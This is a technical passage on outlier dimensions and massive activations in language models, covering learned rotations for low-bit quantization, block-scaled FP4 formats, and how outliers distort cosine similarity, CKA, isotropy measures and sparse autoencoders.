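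Llama 2 degraded more than OPT because its eigenvalues are closer together, so even the smallest components hold a noticeable share of the content. The accuracy figures also depend on the text used to compute the components. The reported figures used examples of instructions and answers, which resemble the test tasks. With Wikipedia text, LLaMA2-70B scored only 69.8 percent.

### Which axes the finished network needs

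Rotating the residual stream removes its outlier coordinates without changing the function the network computes, so a rotated model performs as well as the original before rounding. The alignment of the outliers with the axes is therefore a property of the coordinates in which the model is stored, and the function does not depend on it.

The rotated model still depends on the direction that carried the outlier. Rotating a finished model also does not show whether aligning that direction with an axis helped during training, when the optimizer and the learned scales depended on the axes. The models trained without outliers are better evidence on that question.

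## Learned rotations, small-block number formats and what they show about the basis

Every rotation of the residual stream gives the same model in exact arithmetic, but some rotations are much better than others after rounding. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, rotated LLaMA2-7B in 100 random ways and rounded the weights and activations of each copy to 4 bits. The best and worst copies differed by 13 points in average accuracy on reasoning tasks. With random Hadamard matrices, the difference was 6 points.

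### Learning a rotation step by step

A program can search for a rotation that rounds well without retraining any weights. Liu and colleagues learn one rotation for the whole stream and a smaller one for the value vectors in each layer. They minimise the rounded model's loss on 800 samples of Wikipedia text. Ordinary gradient descent on the entries of R would soon give a matrix that is no longer orthogonal, so they use a method called Cayley SGD:

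1. Run the rounded model and compute G, the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of R. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the program treats it as the identity in this step.
2. Compute Y = ½(RGᵀ − GRᵀ). This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning Yᵀ = −Y. Every small turn of R has the form R + αYR for some skew-symmetric Y, and this particular Y lowers the loss. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would raise it.)
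3. Replace R with (I − ½αY)⁻¹ (I + ½αY) R, where α is the learning rate. For small α this is close to R + αYR. It is also exactly orthogonal, because transposing the product of the first two factors gives its inverse.
4. Repeat 100 times.

In two dimensions, let Y have the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and let α = 0.2. The simple step R + αYR turns the axes by 11.3 degrees but stretches them by 2 percent. Step 3 turns them by 11.4 degrees without stretching them.

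The starting rotation has almost no effect on accuracy after learning. In a test with plain rounding, random rotations averaged 49.4 percent accuracy and Hadamard matrices 59.0 before learning, compared with 61.6 and 61.8 after. When the method also uses online transforms and better weight rounding, the gain over a random Hadamard matrix is modest. Accuracy rose from 63.9 to 65.5 percent in Llama-3-8B, which scores 69.6 without rounding, and from 58.4 to 60.5 in a model with 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 16.2 points for Mistral-7B, but this figure is doubtful. The two baseline scores behind it, 52.7 and 52.4, are identical to those of a different configuration in the same table, which looks like a copying error.

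The best rotation also depends on how the rest of the model is rounded. In LLaMA2-7B, a rotation learned with only the activations rounded gave 64.1 percent after GPTQ rounded the weights. A rotation learned with both weights and activations rounded gave 61.0 percent, presumably because it was partly optimized to reduce weight errors that GPTQ would have corrected anyway.

### What later methods optimize

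Several later methods keep to rotations but minimise a quantity that takes less compute than the model's loss. KurTail minimises the kurtosis of the activations, and DartQuant constrains the shape of their distribution. *DFRot* minimises the rounding error itself. It alternates between rounding the rotated vectors and finding the rotation that brings the originals closest to those rounded vectors. A singular value decomposition gives this rotation directly: if X holds the original vectors and Q the rounded ones, and XᵀQ = UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ. The method needs only a single text of 2,048 tokens as calibration data.

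Other methods go beyond rotations. DuQuant rescales the channels, rotates small blocks of coordinates, reorders the coordinates to even out the blocks, and rotates again. OSTQuant learns scaling factors along with its rotations. FlatQuant learns a general invertible matrix for each layer, built from two small ones to reduce the compute needed to apply it. Such a matrix T can be applied between the norm and the weights, since (WT⁻¹)(Tx) = Wx, but only rotations can be applied to the stream itself without changing the model's function. LATMiX applies a general matrix there anyway. As the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* notes, this preserves the function only approximately, and LATMiX has to restore it by training.

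The table gives Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia text under five methods, with 4-bit weights and activations. Without rounding, the perplexities are 6.14 and 2.86. DFRot's comparison keeps the cache in 16 bits, while *SignRot* rounds it to 4 bits.

| Method | Only rotations? | 8B (DFRot) | 70B (DFRot) | 8B (SignRot) | 70B (SignRot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRot | yes, random | 8.11 | 5.92 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
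| SpinQuant | yes | 7.28 | 6.10 | 7.85 | 6.38 |
| DFRot | yes | 7.78 | 4.97 | – | – |
| DartQuant | yes | – | – | 7.49 | 4.93 |
| OSTQuant | no | 7.24 | 3.97 | – | – |

SpinQuant's figure for the 8B model differs by 0.57 between the two comparisons, far more than the gap between SpinQuant and OSTQuant, so small differences here are weak evidence that one method is better. The methods differ more clearly on the larger model, where SpinQuant is hardly better than a random rotation and OSTQuant recovers most of the loss.

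One argument against rotations is that channels have different means, which a rotation redistributes but doesn't remove. In a rotated Qwen2.5-3B, variation in the channel means caused up to 85 percent of a layer's rounding error, according to the paper on BASE-Q, a method that subtracts a learned offset from each channel.

### Small blocks with their own scale

The methods above mostly use one step size for all coordinates of a token. Newer graphics processors support formats that divide the coordinates into small blocks, each with its own scale. In two of these formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, each element is a 4-bit floating-point number with magnitude 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the representable values are closer together near zero.

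MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two. The scale places the block's largest value between 4 and 8, but the format can't represent values above 6. A largest value of 7.9 is therefore reduced to 6, while a largest value of 8 doubles the scale and becomes 4, leaving the top third of the range unused. NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and a more precise scale, and uses 4.5 bits per number instead of 4.25.

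Quantizing in blocks limits the damage from an outlier to its own block. In the earlier example, one coordinate of the vector is 60 and the other 4,095 are standard normal. If each block of 32 coordinates has its own evenly spaced 4-bit grid, the outlier makes only the other 31 coordinates in its block round to zero, and the other 127 blocks keep a fine grid. The table gives the approximate squared length of the total rounding error for an outlier of 60 and for an outlier of 100.

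| Rotation | Outlier of 60 | Outlier of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 69 |
| One across all 4,096 coordinates | 63 | 90 |
| A separate one in each block | 47 | 59 |

The global rotation cut the error from 4,095 to about 150 when the whole vector shared a single step size. With a separate step size for each block, it reduces the error by almost nothing or increases it. Without rotation, the outlier can add no more to the error than the squared length of its 31 neighbours. A global rotation adds part of the outlier to every block, which raises each block's largest value and therefore its step size. Rotating each block separately spreads the outlier only over its neighbours.

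*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) found that a global rotation in Llama-3-8B removed nearly all of the 1 percent of activations above 3 but more than doubled the share above 1.5, from 5 to 11 percent. With plain rounding to MXFP4, the rotation raised perplexity from 8.23 to 9.56 in Llama-3-8B and from 7.08 to 13.09 in LLaMA2-7B. With GPTQ, Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 7.68 with or without the global rotation and 7.62 with SpinQuant's learned rotation. Random rotations within each block lowered it to 7.14, and learning those rotations lowered it only slightly further, to 7.13.

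*DuQuant++* (2026) adapts DuQuant to MXFP4 by making the rotation blocks the same size as the format's blocks. It drops the reordering and the second rotation, because differences between blocks no longer matter when each has its own scale.

### When rotation helps and when it hurts

In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the scale and the element grid. They rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to five formats, two of which they created by giving MXFP4 and NVFP4 evenly spaced elements. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks with plain rounding; the original model scores 78.9 percent.

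| Format | Elements | Scale | No rotation | Small-block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4, blocks of 32 | evenly spaced | 16-bit | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| MXINT4 | evenly spaced | power of two | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| MXFP4 | floating-point | power of two | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| NVINT4 | evenly spaced | 8-bit | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| NVFP4 | floating-point | 8-bit | 74.7 | 74.1 |

Rotation helps more when the format's elements are evenly spaced and when its scale is a coarse power of two. It hurts only in NVFP4, by 0.7 points, and repeated runs there varied by about 0.3 points. With *QuaRot*'s global rotations, accuracy fell to 62.9 percent in MXFP4 but was 74.1 percent in NVFP4.

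Egiazarian and colleagues attribute the NVFP4 result to rotation's effect on the largest value in each block. Without rotation, this value sets the scale, so the grid can represent it almost exactly. After rotation, its error is the same as the average coordinate's. Rotation also makes the other values easier to round, but this makes up for the loss only if the block is large enough. They proved that rotation gives lower error for very large blocks, and found in simulations and real weights that it gives higher error for small ones.

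It is less clear why global rotation fails in MXFP4. The block-rotation paper attributes the failure to larger values in quiet blocks and a scale that represents large values poorly. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* treats the gap between global and block rotation as an open question. The two rotations would give the same sum of squared block peaks if both made the values in each block perfectly even. In the worked example, global rotation leaves the values far enough from even to make the sums differ. Nobody has made the corresponding measurement on the tested models.

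Rotation can also increase error on floating-point grids for a reason unrelated to outliers. The rounding error on these grids is roughly proportional to the size of each number, so the error in a dot product of activations x and weights w depends on the sum of xᵢ²wᵢ². Let x = (10, 1) and w = (0.1, 1). The sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (7.8, 6.4) and (0.78, −0.64). Their dot product is still 2, but the sum of squared products rises to 53. The sum was smaller in the original axes because the large activation was multiplied by a small weight.

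Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found this arrangement in a value matrix of Llama-3-8B, as the survey describes. In one layer, a random Hadamard matrix improved 8-bit integer rounding by about 1.6 effective bits but worsened 8-bit floating-point rounding by about 0.2. This is a second way trained axes differ from random directions, although the evidence comes from only a few matrices.

Rotation is not yet standard in released models. According to the survey, the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use no rotation for those weights.

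### Rotation during low-precision training

Some developers also train models in these formats and rotate numbers just before multiplying them. Quartet, a method for training in MXFP4, applies Hadamard matrices in blocks of 32. NVIDIA's recipe for NVFP4 uses no rotation in the forward pass and rotates only the inputs used to calculate weight gradients, in blocks of 16. Quartet's successor for NVFP4 also uses no rotation in the forward pass.

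These rotations may mix tokens rather than the coordinates of the stream. The gradient of a weight matrix is the sum over tokens of δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient at its output, and a rotation cancels in this product only if it mixes the tokens being summed over. Rotations in the forward pass do mix coordinates, but they also cancel within a single multiplication. If the stored weights and Adam's averages stay in the original coordinates, Adam still favours the original axes. OrthoAdam, by contrast, rotates the coordinates in which Adam computes its steps. There is therefore little reason to expect rotations used only for rounding to prevent outlier dimensions.

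### Tokens that stay long after rotation

A rotation can't change the length of a token's vector. If the length is L, the largest of the d coordinates has a magnitude of at least L/√d after any rotation. In the second feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B, a few tokens have a hidden value above 1,500 among 11,008 coordinates, so their largest value is still at least 14 after any rotation. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 after a Hadamard rotation. Across the inputs to the output matrices, the rotation reduced the worst ratio of the longest token's peak to the typical token's peak from 4,161 to 461.

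If all tokens share a step size, a token with very large activations coarsens the grid for every other token. Separate step sizes prevent this, but even then two of 2,048 tokens produced 94.7 percent of the squared error in the output of layer 2. This figure somewhat exaggerates their importance, because the next norm divides each token's error by the length of its vector.

The problem is different at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks, where the norm has already given all tokens the same length and an unrotated spike is easy to round. For example, the norm turns the earlier token's spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 into 57 and 29, and rounding that token to 4 bits gives a squared error of about 17. After a random rotation, the coordinates look Gaussian and the error is about 100. A Hadamard matrix instead gives an error of about 8. It produces only four values, ±1.34 and ±0.45,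 because the two spikes add up in half of the coordinates and partly cancel in the rest, an effect that *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) also describes.

*DFRot* tested whether these few tokens explain why Hadamard matrices work better than other random rotations. Keeping the tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits nearly eliminated the gap. The perplexity of Llama-3-8B fell from 10.54 to 7.83 with a random rotation and from 8.20 to 7.82 with a Hadamard matrix.

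Keeping tokens in 16 bits complicates the arithmetic, so researchers have looked for other ways to treat them separately:

- **Give them more weight.** *DFRot* multiplies the error of these tokens by a large factor when it learns the rotation. With no extra weight, learning made LLaMA2-13B worse, and counting only these tokens damaged the others. *InfoQuant* (2026) also gives more weight to tokens with an extreme coordinate.
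- **Move part of the spike into the weights.** *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) rescales the channels before rotating. For a spike of size o that meets weights of at most w, the rotated peak falls from o/√d to about √(ow/d).
- **Align the signs.** With *SignRot*, described earlier, the perplexity of Llama-3-70B fell from 6.60 to 5.88, but 0.44 of this improvement came from a grid that need not be centred on zero. The signs supplied the other 0.28.
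- **Confine them to a prefix.** *PrefixQuant* puts a full stop, a line break and the start marker before every text in LLaMA2-7B. The massive activations then occur only on these three tokens, whose keys and values the program computes once and stores at full precision.

The prefix comes closest to removing the problem, reducing the worst ratio between tokens from 461 to 2.4 and the error in layer 2 from 7.88 to 0.04. The complete method scored about 3 points higher than SpinQuant on Llama-3-8B, but it also trains the weights, so the prefix accounts for only part of that gain.

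### What rounding can reveal about the axes

Rounding error depends on the choice of axes, even though the function the model computes does not. If a random rotation changes the error systematically, the sizes of the model's numbers must be related to the original axes in some way. Like kurtosis, this doesn't show what the numbers represent. For example, a coordinate that is 60 on every token carries no information about the token, while one that is 60 on half of the tokens and −60 on the rest could carry one bit. Both coarsen a token's rounding grid by the same amount.

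Searching for a good rotation can't identify individual coordinates either. If all coordinates share a grid that is symmetric around zero, reordering them or flipping their signs leaves the rounding error unchanged, so every solution has many equally good copies. The best rotation also depends on the number format. A small-block rotation improves Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in MXFP4 but harms it in NVFP4, so a good rotation suits a particular grid and is not the model's natural coordinate system.

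Across models trained with different optimizers, outlier measures failed to predict accuracy after rounding, so the link between outliers and accuracy is loose. The bases that round best on an evenly spaced grid are also poor choices for interpreting individual coordinates. A coordinate that represented a single feature, inactive on most tokens, would have heavy-tailed values. Rotation methods for such grids are instead designed to find a basis in which every coordinate mixes many features and all coordinates look alike.

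## How outlier dimensions distort measures of similarity

Researchers often measure how similar a model's vectors are to learn whether two words have related meanings, whether two layers hold the same information, or whether two models have learned similar things. Rotating all of a model's vectors together does not change most of these measures, so they do not depend on whether an outlier lies along an axis. They do depend on the outlier's size, and one large coordinate can account for nearly the whole result.

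### Cosine similarity as a sum over coordinates

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Written out, it is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + …

If we ignore the first coordinate of u = (10, 1, 2) and v = (10, 2, −1), their dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Including it raises the dot product to 100 and both squared lengths to 105, so the cosine similarity is about 0.95 and the angle between the vectors is only about 18 degrees.

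The effect is weaker when there are many other coordinates, but it is still large. If two vectors have 4,095 unrelated standard normal coordinates and both have a value of 60 in one outlier dimension, their cosine is about 3,600 / 7,695 ≈ 0.47. Without the outlier, the cosine would usually be within 0.03 of zero.

### How few dimensions decide the result

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied this sum to four transformers with 768 coordinates each. They averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also recomputed the cosines without the dimensions that contributed most, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table shows one late layer of each model, along with two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

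| Model | Average cosine | From top dimension | From top three | Explained without top one | Explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99% |
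| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

The last two columns matter more than the others. A coordinate that is large but constant raises every cosine, yet the other coordinates can still determine which pairs are more similar than others. In these models, removing one to three of 768 dimensions changed which pairs counted as similar. (The paper also gives figures for removing five dimensions. For the transformers they are identical to those for three, which looks like a copying error.)

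Timkey and van Schijndel then set single dimensions to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that removing BERT's outliers from only the last layer did little harm. But several of the newer models that Macocco and colleagues tested lost at least 10 points of accuracy without their last-layer outliers. A coordinate's influence on the output depends on the weights applied to it, which cosine similarity ignores.

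### Standardising each coordinate

A simple correction is to replace each coordinate x with

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over many tokens. Every coordinate then has the same variance, so none can dominate.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this makes cosines more informative by comparing them with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets and averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising improved agreement with the human ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks improved agreement in every layer of all four models, though often by less.

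Subtracting the mean was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary a lot between tokens. Suppose an outlier averages 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and the 4,095 other coordinates are standard normal. After centring, the outlier typically contributes about ±900 to the dot product of two tokens, while all the other coordinates together contribute about ±64. The average cosine is zero, but the outlier still determines which tokens look similar.

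With standardised vectors, similarities computed from the later layers matched the human ratings at least as well as those from the middle layers. At least for these word pairs, a few dimensions had made the final layers of these models seem to represent word meaning poorly, which is what earlier studies had concluded.

### Anisotropy and what it measures

Vectors are anisotropic if they cluster around one direction instead of spreading evenly in all directions. Anisotropy is usually measured as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. This average is high in language models, so researchers described their vectors as lying in a narrow cone. In the two most anisotropic layers of each model studied in 2021, three coordinates accounted for between 81 and more than 99 percent of the average. The cone therefore lies along a few coordinate axes, and the vectors are much less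 anisotropic in the other coordinates.

If we scale every vector to length 1 and call their mean m, the average cosine over all pairs is m · m, the squared length of m. It doesn't otherwise depend on how the vectors are spread around m.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued that isotropy should describe this spread instead. In their definition, vectors are isotropic if their variance is the same in every direction. Their score uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components, and its seven steps simplify to

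k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) and IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1).

The number k, also called the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the vectors vary along. It is d if all variances are equal and 1 if all the variance is along one direction.

The table compares the two measures on imaginary models with 4,095 independent standard normal coordinates and one outlier.

| Outlier's mean and standard deviation | Average cosine | IsoScore |
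|---|---|---|
| 60 and 5 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 60 and 30 | 0.39 | 0.007 |
| 0 and 60 | 0 | 0.001 |

Centring the vectors (subtracting their mean) brings the average cosine to zero in all three cases but does not change the IsoScore. A low average cosine after centring is therefore very weak evidence of isotropy.

In GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, Rudman and colleagues found an IsoScore below 0.18 in every layer, which corresponds to fewer than 140 of 768 directions. The score did not fall significantly with depth, although later layers had appeared more anisotropic by average cosine. A single coordinate can cause a low score. If it holds 10 percent of the variance, the participation ratio k can't exceed 1 / 0.1² = 100, however many dimensions the model has. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta et al., 2026) found a much lower participation ratio in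 Qwen-3B than in Mistral-7B, two newer models that scored about the same on a set of reasoning tasks.

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead found that the vectors form separate clusters and argued that they are isotropic within each one. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) removes the dominant directions of each cluster separately. This made the vectors more isotropic than removing the dominant directions of the whole space, even when fewer directions were removed. Different clusters can have different dominant directions, so one correction for the whole space may miss some of them.

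### Is anisotropy a defect?

Standardising improves cosine similarity but doesn't change the model, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would work better if it were isotropic. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy can do harm. Embeddings in well-separated clusters vary most along the directions between the clusters, so a perfectly isotropic space can't contain such clusters. Training a linear classifier also rewards moving the classes further apart, which makes the variance more uneven.

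*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) tested a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning. Raising it in three BERT-like models mainly changed the early layers, while the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. The paper concludes that the outliers in the last layers are crucial to the models' decisions. The removal experiments described earlier make this plausible, but the penalty may also have been too weak to change those outliers.

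### Why CKA depends on a few directions

Cosine similarity can't directly compare vectors from models of different widths. Researchers often use linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this, which compares how two models arrange the same tokens. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, after subtracting every column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

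where ‖ ‖² is the sum of all squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, it stays the same if we rotate either table or multiply it by a constant. The reason is that CKA depends only on the dot products between tokens.

CKA squares these quantities, which gives high-variance directions enormous weight. Suppose two models have 768 directions each. They share one, with a variance of 100, and the other 767 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Given enough tokens,

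CKA = 100² / (100² + 767) ≈ 0.93,

although the shared direction holds only 12 percent of the variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with a related score that adds up singular values without squaring them. That score would be 100 / 867 ≈ 0.12 here.

CKA can also understate similarity. If the models share the 767 small directions but each has its own large one, CKA is 767 / 10,767 ≈ 0.07. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that irrelevant noise can similarly hide the match between two otherwise identical sets of vectors.

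### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Real models show the same problem. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the CKA between nearby layers in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 closely follows the layers' top three principal components. The match disappears when the comparison includes the top ten components.

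*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The middle layers had an average CKA of 0.98, even though the models scored 83 and 24 percent on a mathematics test. Removing the 1 percent of coordinates with the largest average size changed which layers CKA matched with each other. It also lowered the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors, measured after a fixed projection to a common space, from 0.88 to 0.29.

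A coordinate that distorts a similarity measure can still be important to the model, as these were in training. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the large model's vectors, its score fell to 11 percent. Leaving the large coordinates out of the target lowered it further, to 6 percent.

Massive activations cause a separate problem, because a single token can dominate the comparison. If two models both have a massive activation on the first token, their CKA over one text will be close to 1 however much their activations on the other tokens differ. Averaging activations over the tokens of a text doesn't help. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that the averaged vectors of any two words had a cosine of almost exactly 1 until the first position was left out.

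Cárdenas Piepereit also compared Qwen2-0.5B with Google's FLAN-T5, before and after training. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of a point's closest neighbours that are the same in both models.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The untrained networks had a much higher CKA than the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large dimensions in the trained models, which would explain their low CKA. The untrained models' high CKA probably comes from the small sample size. The word lists contained at most 48 words, and with so few points in 768 and 896 dimensions, even two unrelated sets of Gaussian vectors have a CKA of about 0.95.

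Measures based on the order of similarities avoid some of these difficulties. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, note that most measures are sensitive to outliers, so a few extreme points can make two perfectly aligned sets of vectors appear misaligned. Their index is the share of triplets A, B and C in which the same point, B or C, is closer to A in both models. Unrelated models score about 0.5. Disturbing 2 percent of the points affects only 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 percent of the triplets, which limits how much the index can change.

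That guarantee protects against massive activations, which affect few tokens, but not against outlier dimensions. A coordinate that varies strongly on every token contributes to every distance, so it can change the order of any triplet. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deletes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA.

### Compression valleys

Researchers also use these tables of vectors to estimate how much information a layer holds. One measure is the entropy of the singular values σⱼ of X, this time without subtracting the mean:

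H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Low entropy means that a few directions hold nearly all of the squared length. In many models, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again near the output, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation is enough to produce one. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀ and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest σ² is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v. Choosing v along x₀ already gives at least M, so

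p₁ ≥ M / (M + R).

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each. The first token has spikes of 2,000 and 1,000, and all other values are about 0.2 in size. Then M is about 5,000,000 and R is about 164,000, so p₁ is at least 0.97. The entropy is therefore at most 0.52 bits out of a possible 10, however varied the other 999 tokens are.

Entropy fell in the same layers where the first token's vector grew, in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

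They conclude that the middle layers compress information, and they link this to those layers' good performance on tasks such as search and classification. But the theorem concerns the whole table, and its bound holds even if the other tokens keep all their variety. Deleting the first row before computing the entropy would test whether the other tokens are compressed too, without changing the model. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same pattern in Evo, a model of DNA, and got its best vectors from the layer just before the spike.

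There is some evidence of a valley that doesn't come from one long vector. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured an effective rank, which counts the directions in use, for 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. The lowest rank fell strictly between the first and last layers in nearly 100 percent of cases, and in 91 percent after the token vectors were centred and scaled to the same length. However, the test is lenient, because a layer chosen at random from a 32-layer model would pass it 94 percent of the time.

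### What rotation can and can't correct

The measures differ in whether they depend on the axes and in which parts of the data dominate them.

| Measure | Depends on the axes | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between tokens of one model | no | large means, high-variance directions |
| Cosine between vectors of two models | yes | large means, high-variance directions |
| Linear CKA | no | high-variance directions, extreme tokens |
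| Mutual nearest neighbours | no | high-variance directions |
| Entropy of singular values | no | large means, high-variance directions, extreme tokens |
| Correlation neuron by neuron | yes | nothing, since each coordinate counts equally |

Comparing two models neuron by neuron works only if each coordinate has the same role in both. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that this need not be true of independently trained models, because of the rotation symmetry. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that a pure rotation between two models would lower the cosine between their vectors but leave CKA near 1. Rotating one model's vectors to fit the other's before comparing them removes this dependence on the axes.

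Rotating the activations does not reduce the influence of outliers on CKA, or on cosines within one model, because rotation leaves these measures unchanged. Centring removes the effect of a large mean, and standardising also limits the influence of coordinates with high variance. Excluding the first token and the delimiters removes most of the massive activations.

Standardising works only when outliers lie along the axes. In the earlier example, where the outlier has a standard deviation of 30, applying a Hadamard rotation, as *QuaRot* does, gives every coordinate a variance of about 4,995 / 4,096 ≈ 1.2. After centring, standardising divides every coordinate by the same number, so the cosines don't change and the outlier still dominates them. In a rotated model, one would have to find the outlier's direction as a principal component, then remove or rescale that component.

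## How outliers affect sparse autoencoders, probes and other interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers look for directions in the residual stream that represent concepts people can name. Most of their tools sum squares or products of coordinates, so one huge coordinate or one token with extremely large activations can determine the result, as it can with cosine similarity and CKA.

### Sparse autoencoders and squared error

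A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few directions at a time. Its encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each of m features, where m is several times d. The TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths, for example 64, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then returns

x̂ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and each fⱼ is a unit vector. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over tokens, in the hope that each fⱼ will stand for one concept.

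Squared error gives long vectors most of the influence. In the earlier example of a text with 1,000 tokens, the first token has a squared length of about 5,000,000 and every other token about 164. An error of 1 percent of the first vector's length adds about 500 to the squared error, roughly as much as returning zero for three ordinary tokens. An autoencoder that reconstructed the first token perfectly and returned zero for the other 999 would still account for 97 percent of the text's total squared length.

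Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most, held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. Let w be this share, E₁ the fraction of variance that the autoencoder misses along the component, and E₂ the fraction it misses everywhere else. The total fraction missed is

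E = w E₁ + (1 − w) E₂.

Autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost exactly, so nearly all of their error is in the remaining variance. If E is the fraction of total variance that an autoencoder misses and w is the first component's share of total variance, then the autoencoder misses a fraction E₂ ≈ E / (1 − w) of the variance outside the first component. For Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33.0 percent of the variance outside the first component, about 890 times the reported error E.

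The problem is worse in short texts. Delisle and Tan cut theirs at 128 tokens, so first tokens were common. In their test of a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 88 percent in 128-token texts and 33 percent in 2,049-token texts. The error outside that component was 8 times the reported error in the short texts and 1.5 times in the long ones.

### Why the most important features are the least stable

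Training an autoencoder twice from different random weights gives partly different features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

A two-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose the spike is (10, 0). One run may rebuild it from the single feature (1, 0) with strength 10. Another may use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with strength 6.25 each, and a third (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with strength 8.33 each. All three reconstructions are exact, and TopK does not penalize strength. Deleting (0.8, 0.6) from the second run leaves (5, −3.75), which has a large value in the second coordinate where there should be 0. This makes the feature look essential, although another run may not contain it. In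 four models, deleting only the part of each top feature that lay outside the first component caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage.

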